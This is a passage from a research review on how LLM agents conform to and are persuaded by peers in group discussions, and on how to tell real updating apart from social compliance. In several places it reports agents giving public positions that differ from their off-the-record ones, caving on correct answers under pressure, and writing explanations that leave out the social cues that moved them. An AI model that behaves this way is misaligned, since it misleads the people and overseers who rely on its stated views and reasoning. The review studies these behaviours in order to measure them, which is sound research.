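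In another experiment, the prompt described past meetings in which the group had backed one speaker's proposals. Four of the six models followed this speaker more often than someone who did not appear in the record. When a different speaker wore the same colour of shirt as the popular one, three models followed that speaker more often than one in another colour, one did so less often, and two never followed either. Shirt colour is irrelevant to the choice of fruit, but the record of past meetings isn't purely social pressure. Someone whose proposals have won by 15 votes to 4 may have good judgment, and their opinion also helps predict how the group will vote.

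### Comparing internal activity

Bito and colleagues also looked for signs that normative and informational influence work differently inside Llama-3.1-70B. A language model processes its prompt in a sequence of layers, and the activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, or vector. They recorded these vectors just before the model produced its first token. At each layer, they subtracted the vector for the secret ballot from the one for the named ballot, which gave a difference *a*. They did the same for peers who had and had not seen the room, which gave a difference *b*. They then calculated the cosine similarity:

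cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the two differences point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It was below zero up to about layer 25 and rose quickly in the last five layers, where the model prepares its output. They tentatively conclude that the model may represent the two kinds of conformity differently.

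However, the vectors come from comparing prompts, so a difference between them need not reflect a difference in motive. One pair of prompts differs in a sentence about ballots and the other in a sentence about wall colour and lighting. Early layers would probably respond differently to the wording even if the model later treated both as the same reason to follow the group. The subtraction also doesn't separate votes that followed the peers from votes that did not. As a check, the experimenter could describe the named ballot in two unrelated wordings and add a pair of sentences about something irrelevant. The two wordings should produce similar differences, and the irrelevant pair should produce a dissimilar one.

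Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, used stronger checks on factual questions. They first tried to read an agent's own multiple-choice answer from its activity. To test this method, they ordered agents to report a particular letter whatever they thought. The method did not rank the agent's own letter first in any of 1,000 cases, so they stopped relying on it. They then looked for a fact that the agent needs but never states, such as a landmark's country when the question asks for that country's capital, and compared its signal with that of an unrelated country. Adding the signal for the unstated fact back into the activity of agents that had given in restored the original answer in some cases in two of the four models. Bito and colleagues did not test whether changing the activity would change the vote.

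### On and off the record

Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, collected public and confidential answers from the same agent at the same point in a discussion. Two copies of one model, given roles that inclined them to opposite sides, discussed whether to promote a candidate, endorse a climate bill or submit a scientific manuscript. These decisions have no answer key, though they depend on professional judgment as well as values.

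In each of five rounds, both agents filled in a survey and stated a position with a short explanation, first off the record and then publicly. Only the public statement entered the history that both agents could read. Combining ten models, three decisions, five versions of the background and five repeats gave 750 discussions.

The baseline version described only the roles. Two versions gave the first agent a reason to please the second, such as a past favour or a future decision about its career. In the manuscript discussion, for example, the senior coauthor who wanted to delay publication would also lead the committee deciding on the first agent's tenure. The other two versions added background that supported the first agent's own side.

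The first agent's public and off-the-record positions differed in 2.8 percent of turns at baseline, 0.5 percent when the background supported its side, and 39.9 percent when it had a reason to please the other agent. The low baseline shows that asking for an off-the-record answer doesn't by itself produce a different position. In the versions with a reason to please, the rate was above 90 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. In one discussion, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite explained off the record that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence".

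Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues give a standard error of 1.3 points for the 39.9 percent, about what 1,500 independent answers would produce. But the answers come from 300 discussions of only three decisions, and an agent that takes a public position in one round often keeps it in the next. The uncertainty about how models behave in other situations is therefore much larger.

The size of the gap also doesn't fully measure social pressure, because pressure can affect the confidential answer too. The table shows how often the first agent agreed with the second agent's public position.

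| Model | Baseline, public | Baseline, off the record | Future stakes, public | Future stakes, off the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.0% | 10.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 0% | 10.7% | 26.7% |

GPT-5.4's answers shifted in both channels, but much further in public. Under future stakes, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's public and confidential answers never differed, but it agreed far more often than at baseline. DeepSeek V3.2 agreed more often in confidential answers than in public ones. One of its confidential answers gave the coauthor's influence on tenure as a reason why its "actual view" was to delay the manuscript. An experimenter who looked only at the gap between channels would have found no effect in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and misread the direction of the effect in DeepSeek V3.2. Comparing each channel with its own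 baseline avoids both mistakes.

Agents' private answers can shift more than their public ones. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), groups of ten agents discussed factual questions while three of them kept repeating a false answer. The other agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6 percent of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7 percent. Part of the gap may arise because agents can avoid answering during a discussion but are asked directly for an answer in private. Answering privately removes the audience but not the influence of what an agent has already read, so a private answer given after a discussion can't replace a baseline without peers.

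### A review or an instruction to agree

A model may read "This vote will be used in your performance review" as an instruction. If it has just read that everyone it consulted prefers bananas, it could take the sentence as a hint that whoever wrote the prompt wants it to vote for bananas. It would then be obeying the prompt rather than seeking its peers' approval.

The experimenter can test this by stating what the review rewards. One version would reward agreement with the team, another would reward independent judgment, and a third would leave the criterion open, as Bito and colleagues did. If the model follows its peers in the first version and its own preference in the second, it is following the stated incentive. The third version would show what the model assumes by default. Telling the model to vote with the group would show the effect of a direct instruction.

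A review could also increase informational influence, because it implies that someone will judge the vote's quality, which gives the model a reason to look for the better answer. A condition in which only a supervisor sees the vote would therefore help. If the review raises conformity just as much when the peers can't see the vote, the effect doesn't depend on their approval.

The sentences about relationships have a similar problem. Unlike strangers, regular teammates have already worked with the model and will do so again, and the model may treat their judgment as more reliable because of that past. Both versions should describe the same past and differ only in whether the group will meet again.

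The background stories that Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues used contain no explicit instructions to agree, but some come close. In one version of the climate discussion, the first agent's organisation had once hidden its doubts, publicly supported the coalition's chair and later received a large grant. If the chair had instead helped the organisation for unrelated reasons, the organisation would still owe the chair a debt, but the agent would have no example of hiding doubts to imitate.

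Removing the suspect instructions is a more direct test. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) wrote 100 scenarios about social and political norms, such as a rule that all employees must return to the office. Sixteen of the 20 agents in each group received a private belief that opposed the norm, a goal of fitting in, and a description of how much support the norm seemed to have. Depending on the model, 64 to 94 percent of these agents did not oppose the norm in the discussion. Without the goal and the description, the range was 52 to 92 percent.

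YS concludes that instructions don't explain the conformity, but this holds better for some models than for others. With a shortened prompt, the conformity rate fell from 92 to 52 percent in Llama 3.3 70B but only from 94 to 92 percent in Kimi-K2.7, and it rose from 79 to 89 percent in DeepSeek V4 Pro. These remaining rates aren't estimates of normative influence, because the shortened prompt still showed who had endorsed the norm and neutral statements counted as conforming. The agents also gave their private views before the discussion, so the private and public answers differ in what the agents had read as well as in who could see the answers. An anonymous version of the same discussion would remove the difference in what they had read.

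### One vote repeated 120 times

Bito and colleagues ran GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 at temperature 0 and the two Llama models at 0.1, but could not set the temperature of GPT-5.1. If the 120 votes in a condition were independent, a rate near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 9 points. But at temperature 0, most votes repeat the same calculation, so they show how a model answers one prompt and its swapped version, not how it responds to public ballots in general.

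Low temperatures also exaggerate small preferences. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the odds between two tokens to the tenth power. Suppose a model at temperature 1 would vote for bananas 65 percent of the time, which is odds of 13 to 7. At 0.1, the odds become about 490 to 1, and the model votes for bananas 99.8 percent of the time. Llama-3.1-70B's 100 percent on the named ballot may therefore reflect only a moderate preference. At temperature 1, the percentage might be low enough to show whether a review or a continuing relationship raises it.

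Sampling at temperature 1, or reading the token probabilities, would solve this second problem. Solving the first problem requires more material. An experimenter could use 30 choices, describe the public and secret ballots in five ways each, and treat both the choices and the wordings as clusters in the analysis.

### From fruit to convictions

A model that changes its vote about fruit loses nothing it cares about, as far as anyone can tell, and its preference is only a line in the prompt. On a moral question, public pressure might have less effect, or might even make an agent hold its answer more firmly. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) compared anonymous and identified votes on difficult science questions. Revealing identities raised the rate at which GPT-5 voted for its own answer from 81.0 to 88.4 percent, and the share of votes that ended in a tie from 14.1 to 23.2 percent. These questions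 were factual rather than moral, but the result shows that revealing identities doesn't always produce agreement.

To test the promise question, the experimenter should start from the rating the agent gives on its own instead of assigning one. The agent and its peers should also state separate opinions rather than decide jointly, so that the peers' wishes don't give the agent a reason to go along with them.

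A weak effect could still mean only that the agent was surer about the promise than about the fruit. The experimenter can check this by pairing each moral question with a question of taste that the agent answers equally consistently. If it rates the promise 5 in 80 percent of solo runs, it should also give the same answer to the matching question in 80 percent of them. Suppose that, after subtracting the effect of publicity without peers, a public ballot raises adoption by 15 points on the questions of taste and 2 points on the moral questions. The agent's consistency could not explain that difference, and a study of fruit alone would have greatly overstated how much social pressure changes its moral answers.

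## Whether a changed answer reflects a changed judgment

Suppose the controls show that the focal agent in the promise trial would not have moved from 5 to 2 without its peers. The experimenter can then question it further, for instance by asking how far it agrees with the others, arguing against its new answer, making it answer before it writes any reasoning, or giving it a related case. An agent that had only given in to its peers could pass most of these tests.

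### Agreeing with a peer and changing an answer

In Qian's debates on 50 opinion questions, each model first answered alone and then debated with one or two others. On every turn, it wrote a reply, labelled how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and again chose an option for the original question. Some turns included a friendly instruction to look for common ground, some included a hostile instruction to look for weaknesses, and some included neither.

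Across the six combinations of models and group size, models reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3 percent of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5 to 19.3 percent under hostile ones. But a model's option at its last turn in a debate was the same as its initial one in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of comparisons.

A separate model that saw neither the labels nor the instructions gave the same label to 82 to 92 percent of the replies, which suggests the labels were mostly accurate. But a label describes how much a reply agrees with the message it answers, and two models that already hold the same view can strongly agree without either changing its mind. Even with no instruction about tone, models strongly agreed with most messages, so they often had little reason to reconsider.

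The figure of over 92 percent is therefore weak evidence of how models respond to opposition. Qian's counts for turns that followed a mostly disagreeing reply are more informative. In two-model debates, models switched options on about 12 percent of these turns when they came from different developers, and on 22 to 25 percent otherwise. Some of them might have switched anyway. The study did not test this by having models choose again without a peer.

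On these turns, the models' choices matched their replies. Models that strongly agreed with the objection switched every time in debates between models from one developer, and 55 percent of the time in the mixed debates. Those that mostly disagreed with it switched at most 3.1 percent of the time. But each figure for strong agreement comes from only 16 to 20 turns, and the prompt required models to keep their choice consistent with their reply.

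Even when an agent switches its answer in response to a good argument, its moral judgment can stay the same. In one debate, GPT-5.6 Terra had called homosexuality "not a moral issue", arguing that an orientation harms nobody. Inkling replied that people usually take the survey question to be about whether same-sex relationships are acceptable. Terra found this persuasive and switched to "morally acceptable", but it had changed only its reading of the question, not its view of those relationships. The reverse happened when Inkling made its concession about university education, giving up a reason but keeping its option.

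Qian secretly told one model to oppose the other's last message, which mainly made the debate sound more heated. The share of recipients that mostly disagreed in return rose from 25.7 to 76.0 percent, but the share that switched options rose only from 6.4 to 7.7 percent.

### Whether the new answer survives a challenge

Psychologists often treat a lasting change as a sign of real persuasion. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), a study of human participants, argues that a temporary change is hard to distinguish from public compliance, in which people adjust their answers to avoid conflict or gain rewards while privately keeping their old attitudes. This is a good reason to doubt changes that fade, but it does not show that lasting changes were made for good reasons.

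Wang and Koch tested whether models would keep the moral ratings that had been planted without any argument. When a model adopted a planted rating, they presented the dilemma again in a separate call, with an argument for the model's original rating. The table shows how often the model still favoured the planted rating.

| Model | Planted rating survived |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% |
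| Qwen-3.7-Max | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 86% |

Seven of the eight models each kept between 26 and 47 percent of the planted ratings after being given an argument for a view the model itself had held. Nobody had given the models a reason for the planted ratings, so keeping one can't be evidence that a model had a reason for it.

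How the prompt had introduced the rating made little difference at this stage. GPT-4o kept between 23 and 32 percent of the ratings it had adopted, whether the prompt had presented them as a memory, an instruction or a suggestion. The figure was about 24 percent whether the rating supposedly came from the model itself, the user or another AI. Wang and Koch conclude that the framing affects whether a model adopts a position but not whether it keeps it.

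That comparison is weaker than it looks because it includes only the trials in which the model adopted the planted rating. GPT-4o adopted the rating much less often when it was attributed to another AI than when it was presented as GPT-4o's own. The ratings it adopted from another AI probably come mostly from dilemmas where its rating was easy to change, so the two survival rates are based on different sets of dilemmas. A fairer comparison would include only the dilemmas on which the model adopted the same planted rating under every attribution.

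The second call also repeated the sentence that had planted the rating, so it tested whether that sentence could outweigh an argument rather than whether the model remembered anything. Within a session, the new answer stays in the transcript, and merely having stated it can make the model keep it. In Qian's debates, Qwen3.8-27B gave its eventual choice an average probability of 46 percent when it saw only the question, and 93 percent once the prompt also included its own answer and the start of the debate. Qian attributes the increase to the model having stated an answer rather than to the debate.

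#### Eight unrelated questions later

*Persuasion Propagation in LLM Agents* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a changed stance persists when no counterargument follows. The researchers asked three small models for their stance on contested claims, such as whether social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. A short message then argued for the opposite stance, using one of five persuasion tactics. After eight unrelated questions, the researchers asked for the stance again. The table shows how often the stance had changed and stayed changed, for four of the tactics and for a baseline that used no tactic.

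| Tactic | GPT-4.1-nano | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 32.7% | 86.7% |
| Logic | 63.3% | 42.3% | 71.9% |
| Evidence | 68.4% | 45.9% | 80.6% |
| Authority | 69.4% | 43.9% | 75.0% |
| Urgency | 66.3% | 41.8% | 65.8% |

The baseline, which serves the same purpose as a no-peer control, accounts for most of the lasting changes. Persuasion added 12 to 18 percentage points to the baseline rate in GPT-4.1-nano and 9 to 13 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, but Llama-3.1-8B changed its stance less often with persuasion than without it.

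Whether a change lasted also didn't show whether the reason for it was good. Time pressure is no reason to think that platforms should be liable, yet in GPT-4.1-nano it produced lasting changes about as often as evidence did, and more often than logic. But the evidence may not have been a much better reason, because another language model wrote each message as a single sentence.

#### Challenging the reason

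A more revealing challenge would target the reason the agent was given. In the case of Sam's promise to keep quiet about a friend's gambling debts, suppose the agent moves its answer to 2, in favor of silence, after a peer points out that the friend's business partner already knows about the debts. The experimenter then corrects one fact. In half the runs, the agent learns that the partner doesn't know about the debts, and in the other half, it learns that the friend's firm is eight years old, not ten.

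If the peer's reason changed the agent's rating, the agent should move back towards its earlier rating after the first correction and stay at 2 after the second. An agent that stays at 2 in both cases has kept the answer after losing the reason for it. One that goes back in both cases may just be yielding to the latest message. With this test, an experimenter would not have to count refusing to change as a good result, because an agent that updates should sometimes change its answer back.

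### Answers that come before the reasoning

Batra and colleagues looked at when a changed answer first becomes visible. They took responses in which an agent had just changed its answer, deleted its written reasoning, and made it answer immediately after reading that round's messages. They then checked whether this forced answer matched the new answer the agent had given after reasoning.

| Answer changes already visible before any reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
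|---|---|---|---|
| In a debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| In reflection without peers | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

On questions where answers changed in both conditions, the average gap was 41 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B, 36 for Gemma-4-E4B and 16 for Llama-3.1-8B. The match was poor without peers, so the method does not simply favour early answers on questions where the answer changed. When agents kept their earlier answer, the forced answer matched it 97 to 99 percent of the time in both conditions. These rates combine questions about facts, values and safety, so they don't show whether moral answers change equally early.

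To check whether the amount of text before the answer mattered, Batra and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-9B's deleted reasoning with a repeated sentence about working carefully. The match was 62.9 percent in debate and 15.6 percent in reflection, so the gap remained. When they instead inserted reasoning the model had written for a different question, the match was 52.6 percent in debate and 48.0 percent in reflection, which almost closed the gap.

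They take the second result as evidence that unrelated reasoning does not preserve the effect of peers. But the gap closed mainly because the match in reflection more than doubled. Many of the questions had only two options, so if a forced answer to one of them differed from the agent's old answer, it had to match the new one. If irrelevant text confused the agent into choosing at random, its answers to these questions would match half the time, which is close to both figures. The unrelated reasoning may therefore simply have disrupted the model.

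#### Why an early answer can still be an update

Batra and colleagues suggest that, in many turns, the agent's written reasoning elaborates on a decision the agent has already made. The agent could still have considered its peers' arguments before deciding, because a language model processes its whole prompt before it produces the first token of its reply. On value questions in the same study, the peers' reasoning had about twice as much effect as their stated answers. The agent's own reasoning might have been unnecessary because a peer had already supplied the argument. A person can likewise be convinced by an article before explaining why.

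An agent that noticed only that two peers disagreed could produce the same result on the early-answer test. To check for this, the experimenter could force an early answer after each of an answer with no argument, a flawed argument and a sound argument. If the sound argument moves the early answer more than the flawed one does, the agent distinguished between them while reading. If all three move it equally, the agent probably followed the peers' answer.

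A late change doesn't prove careful thought either. The agents chose their words partly at random, so their reasoning could drift towards a different answer by chance. In reflection there was no new message to cause a change, so such drift may explain why so few changes were visible early.

#### The reasons an agent gives

If an agent settles on an answer before it writes anything, its explanation may not describe what changed the answer. Soffer and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models' written reasoning often left out the social cues that had influenced their answers. An agent can therefore follow a majority and then explain its new answer by discussing only the question.

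A model's final answer can also contradict its reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes this dissociation in reasoning models that abandon correct answers when someone expresses doubt or appeals to consensus or authority. A judge who read only the reasoning could miss that the model gave in.

A model's confidence in its new answer is also a poor sign that it had a good reason to change. In Hu and Qu's experiments on factual and reasoning questions, models that abandoned a correct answer under pressure gave their new, wrong answer an average probability of 92 percent, about the same as the 90 percent they had given the correct answer before the pressure. They had initially given the wrong answer only 6 percent.

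Stated reasons are still useful because an experimenter can test them. Suppose the agent says it moved to 2 because it had overlooked a third person who relies on the promise. The experimenter can replace that point in the peer's message with something of equal length and rerun the trial many times. If the agent still moves to 2 as often as before, the reason it gave wasn't necessary for the change. If it moves only as often as it does when the peer gives an answer without an argument, the explanation was probably accurate.

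### What the agent does afterwards

Jeong and colleagues also studied whether persuasion affects later behaviour. After trying to persuade an agent about one of the contested claims, they had it write code or research a topic on the web, both unrelated to the claim. Agents that had changed their stance did not differ significantly from those that had not, either in how they revised their code or in how they searched.

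In a second experiment, instead of trying to persuade the agent, the researchers told it just before its research task that it believed the claim, disbelieved it or was neutral. Agents told they believed the claim ran an average of 3.2 searches and visited 4.4 different web pages, compared with 4.3 searches and 5.3 pages for neutral agents. Agents told they disbelieved it behaved almost exactly like neutral ones. Jeong and colleagues conclude that a belief influences behaviour more when it is part of the agent's initial context than when the agent acquires it in conversation.

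However, the agents had not been persuaded of anything in this experiment, and it is unclear why believing a claim about Mars missions, for example, should reduce web searches. The wording of the instruction may have mattered more than the belief. A comparison in a revised version of the paper points the other way, with agents that had changed their stance after an evidence-based message running more searches than those that had not (5.3 compared with 3.3). That comparison is also hard to interpret, because the agents that changed their stance may have differed from the others to begin with.

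The revised version shows that even a neutral conversation before the task changed how agents searched. An experimenter therefore has to compare a persuasive conversation with a neutral one of the same length.

Even a clear effect would not have been evidence of updating, because the tasks were unrelated to the claims. Someone who becomes convinced that platforms should be liable for harmful posts has no reason to consult fewer websites about diabetes. If an agent did so, that would suggest the conversation had affected it by some means other than reasons.

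A useful test of behaviour needs a task to which the new judgment applies. For example, the experimenter could have the agent draft Sam's emails, including a reply to the business partner when she asks whether there is anything she should know before she invests. An agent that now rates telling her as 2 should leave the debts out of its draft. If it reveals them, its rating did not guide its reply. Jeong and colleagues cite *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) as evidence that changes in a model's stated beliefs can come with changes in how it uses tools.

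### Relevantly similar cases

A reason usually applies to more than one case. If it changed the agent's judgment about Sam, it should also affect the agent's judgments in other cases where it applies, but not in the rest. Checking this could reveal more than checking whether the new answer persists, because an agent that only copied its peers' rating would have no way of knowing which other judgments to change.

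Suppose the agent moved to 2 after reading this argument: "He admitted the debts because he trusted Sam. If Sam tells, he may hide his next problem from everyone." The experimenter then removes the peers' names and ratings, keeps the argument in the prompt, and asks about new cases. The table uses invented figures to show how far three kinds of agent might shift towards keeping the secret or the promise, compared with their ratings of the same cases without discussion.

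| New case | Took up the reason | Became stricter about promises | Repeats low ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague confides in Ana about his drinking. She made no promise, and his manager asks her about it. | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Sam's friend has died, and the partner is still about to invest. | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ben has promised to meet a friend for lunch, but a stranger needs his help. | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
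| Ana's case again, with the scale reversed so that 7 means keeping quiet. | +1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

Ana's case tells a different story from Sam's and involves no promise, but her colleague might well hide his next problem if she tells. The second case shares nearly all its details with Sam's, but the friend can no longer hide anything. An agent that responded only to similar wording would shift more in the second case, while one that accepted the reason would shift more in Ana's. Reversing the scale helps identify an agent that merely prefers low numbers.

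It is best to compare shifts in the ratings rather than the ratings themselves. An agent could accept the argument about trust and still think Ana should answer the manager, perhaps because the colleague drives a school bus. Its rating would then still favour telling, but less strongly than before the discussion. Before the experiment, people on both sides of the original dilemma should also agree on where the reason applies, because a shared feature that matters to one person may seem irrelevant to another.

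The choice of test cases depends on the type of argument. In one experiment, *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* had agents try to change one another's responses to moral problems, either with information or by appealing to values. Information about how often gamblers lose their partners' money should affect answers wherever that risk arises, even if nobody made a promise. An appeal to loyalty should also affect answers in cases where no money is at stake.

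Some changes to a case should not change the verdict. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that training made a model less sensitive to the order of the options. Reversing the order changed its verdict in 6.6 percent of the most ambiguous moral scenarios, down from 14.3 percent before training. But when the model was given the same conflict from each side, it still sided with both narrators 44.0 percent of the time, compared with 45.3 percent before. To test whether a model agrees with whoever tells the story in Sam's dilemma, the experimenter could have the friend describe the situation in half the runs and the business partner in the other half, with the same facts in both versions.

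If the agent's new judgment transferred to the right cases, that would be good evidence that it had understood a reason and applied it. It would suggest that the agent had some of the understanding Eleanor lacked in Hills's example. But an agent can apply a bad reason just as consistently. If a peer convinces it that people who break one promise soon break them all, it may become stricter about every promise it judges, including the one about Ben's lunch. The experimenter would still need sound and flawed arguments to find out whether the agent accepts good reasons more readily than bad ones.

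## Scripted peers, free discussion and models that recognise the test

Most of the controls described so far need scripted peers. If the experimenter decides what the peers say, two conditions can differ in a single feature, and that feature is then the only likely cause of a difference in the focal agent's answers. In a free discussion, the agents write their own messages, so the number on each side changes from round to round and early speakers influence later ones. An agent that wins the others over may have had the best argument or merely the most supporters.

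But a scripted peer can't answer an objection or concede a point, which are two of the main ways a discussion could improve a moral judgment. Its arguments may also be weaker than sincere ones. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models defending a position to a judge won more often when the position matched their prior beliefs. An experiment in which a model argues for whatever rating it is assigned may therefore understate the effect of good arguments.

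Scripted peers and free discussion can give different results. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a review of social simulations with language models, repeated an experiment in which an agent read how many others had chosen each answer to a multiple-choice question. In a second version, the agents talked at a round table, and the agent being tested had to work out the others' opinions. The odds that it changed its answer were about 1.5 times as high when it read the tally. The paper concludes that the herd behaviour was probably an artifact of the original design. However, the round table also made the peers' opinions less explicit and the experiment harder to recognise, so the comparison doesn't show which change lowered the odds.

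### Six rounds in search of a consensus

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) studied free discussion of moral dilemmas. Earlier experiments found that human groups are more willing than individuals to accept harm to one person for the benefit of many. To see whether groups of agents show the same shift, the researchers tested GPT-4.1 and five open-weight models.

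In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote a private argument and rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds with the goal of reaching consensus. Each copy then wrote a private reflection and gave a final rating, with instructions to assume that the others would not see its response.

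Groups gave higher ratings in personal dilemmas, which involve direct harm such as pushing someone to their death to save five others. Being in a group multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8, with no significant difference between pairs and triads. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch that kills one person to save several. When analysed separately, all six models shifted in the same direction, although GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in triads.

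One printed discussion shows how such a shift can happen. Two agents discuss a wartime dilemma in which a parent must choose which of two children to hand over for a fatal medical experiment, or lose both. The first agent rates the choice 2 and the second rates it 3. The next ratings are 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6, and they stay at 6 until the end. Each agent praises the other's points and sometimes goes a little further. In the private reflections, one agent stays at 6 and the other moves to 7. That move is a flip but not an adoption, because neither agent had given a 7 before. Neither agent ever had a majority to follow.

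The table lists possible explanations for the shift and how far the design rules them out.

| Explanation | Does the design rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Random variation | Largely. The shift appeared in six models, over many dilemmas and repeated trials. |
| A more capable model persuades a weaker one | Yes. All members of a group are copies of one model. |
| Titles or reputations | Yes. The agents have only neutral names. |
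| Discussion raises ratings of any decision | Partly. Ratings of impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly. |
| Agents agree only because others are watching | Partly. The final rating is private, but the agent still sees its public ones. |
| Agents change their minds when they answer again | No. Solo agents answer once, and group members answer seven times. |
| The instructions cause the shift | No. Only the group prompt mentions consensus and invites agents to adjust their opinion. |
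| Peers' ratings, their reasons or the speaking order | No. All three vary together. |

Even in the first row, the p-values are probably too small. The statistical model allows for differences between dilemmas but not between discussions, so two agents that talked each other up to 6 count as independent evidence. All six models would still be unlikely to move the same way by chance.

The recordings could help show whether the group instructions alone change the ratings, because the first speaker in each discussion gives a rating before anyone else has spoken. If these opening ratings are already higher than the solo ratings, the group prompt explains part of the shift. This is plausible, since debate instructions changed Gemini's verdicts on everyday conflicts in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study before it had read any other answer. Testing the effect of answering repeatedly would require solo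 agents that answer seven times, like the reflection control that Batra and colleagues used.

The shift may not be specifically utilitarian either. The models' average solo ratings of personal dilemmas ranged from 2.66 to 3.56, below the midpoint of 4, so if discussion merely pulled ratings towards the middle, the agents would still seem more accepting of harm. An experimenter could check this with dilemmas that agents rate above 4 when alone. A utilitarian shift should raise those ratings, while a pull towards the middle should lower them.

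Keshmirian and colleagues used further questionnaires to look for the attitude behind the shift, but the results are hard to interpret. They report that equal concern for everyone's welfare rose in groups when results from all the models were combined. Taken at face value, however, their figures for individual models show it falling in five of the six, significantly in three. Willingness to harm someone for a greater benefit rose significantly in five models. They also report that Llama 3.3 groups became more favourable to some decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which sounds more like general leniency than concern for the greater good.

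### Replaying a recorded discussion

An experimenter can combine the two approaches by recording a free discussion, stopping it just before one agent's turn, and running that turn many times with one feature of the earlier messages changed. The messages come from a real exchange, but the experimenter controls the comparison. Batra and colleagues did this when they removed the answers or the reasoning from recorded messages and swapped the labels showing who wrote them.

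In the wartime discussion, the first agent has answered 2, the second has answered 3, and the first is about to answer again. The table shows invented average ratings for the first agent's next turn, with 100 runs per version.

| Second agent's message | Average rating |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 3.8 |
| Paraphrased | 3.8 |
| Rating deleted, reasons kept | 3.6 |
| Reasons deleted, rating kept | 2.7 |
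| Whole message deleted | 2.5 |

In this example, the first agent would have risen from 2 to 2.5 on average without its peer. The message adds another 1.3 points, and most of that comes from the text of its reasons. Testing whether the reasons themselves persuaded the agent would still require the controls for length and argument quality. Editing the peer's message cannot test the effect of the instruction to reach a consensus, so the experimenter could also restore the whole message and delete that instruction.

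Rerunning the unedited version is essential because experimenters tend to pick discussions in which an agent changed its answer, and some of those changes happened by chance. If the agent moved to 4 in the recorded discussion but averages 2.6 when the same turn runs again, there is little influence to explain.

A paraphrase control shows whether editing a message has an effect in itself. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026) used one with real online discussions. The study revised the last message from another user before a model predicted someone's stance, and one version only reworded that message. Three people checked whether 540 revisions followed the intended strategy, fitted the conversation and kept to the same topic.

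A replay becomes less realistic if it keeps the original messages that followed the edited one. In the wartime discussion, the second agent introduces the idea of "moral resilience", and the first agent repeats it. Deleting the idea from the second agent's message would leave the first agent replying to something nobody had said. The experimenter can either measure only the next turn, which shows the immediate effect of the edit, or let the agents write a new continuation, which shows the effect on the final outcome. New continuations need many more runs because each discussion can develop differently.

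If a model's internals are accessible, an experimenter can leave the text intact and stop the agent from using part of it. Batra and colleagues blocked attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens, from reaching the messages of peers who disagreed, and compared this with replacing those messages with neutral filler. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, blocking attention removed the whole measured effect of the messages and pushed the agents slightly the other way. In Qwen3.5-9B it removed only 80 percent of the effect, because most of that model's layers also pass information along by another route. Anyone using this method would therefore have to check that the model has no such route.

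### Positions given and positions assigned

An agent's starting position can be elicited (the agent gave it) or assigned by the prompt. Bito and colleagues assigned a favourite fruit, for instance, and many of the "earlier answers" in Hao and colleagues' test of wrong arguments were not the model's own. An agent that leaves an assigned position may be returning to its own view.

An answer elicited from the agent and one written for it can look identical to the agent. Hao and colleagues' prompt has a line for the agent's previous answer, and a model that reads it in a new call has no memory of whether it gave that answer. The two differ in how likely the agent is to give them when left alone. An elicited answer can still be one the agent rarely gives, so moving away from it may also be a correction.

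The first check is to sample the agent's answers with no earlier answer in the prompt. The second is to assign it an earlier answer and ask again without peers. Suppose the agent in the promise trial answers 2 in 70 percent of solo runs with no earlier answer in the prompt. When the prompt says its earlier answer was 5, it goes back to 2 in 45 percent of runs without peers and in 60 percent with three peers who answer 2. The peers therefore account for only 15 of those 60 percentage points.

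Those 15 points might still come from peers helping the agent return to its usual answer. A third check therefore reverses the positions, so that the prompt assigns 2 and the peers answer 5. If the peers raise adoption of 5 only from 8 to 12 percent, the agent is much easier to move towards its usual answer than away from it.

Pairing opposite conditions is another partial solution. Choi and colleagues told GPT-4o to be neutral in debates on five policy questions, but a pre-test with balanced arguments showed that it had leanings on particular topics, so they ran each condition in both directions. The "neutral" agent favoured the proposal in 63.5 percent of turns when two debaters supported it and one opposed it, and in 39.4 percent when one supported it and two opposed it. Half the difference, about 12 points, is an estimate of the larger side's advantage. The midpoint, 51.5 percent, suggests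 little overall leaning, although leanings on different topics may cancel out. Pairing keeps the agent's leanings from biasing the average, but it does not show which changes were returns to the agent's own view.

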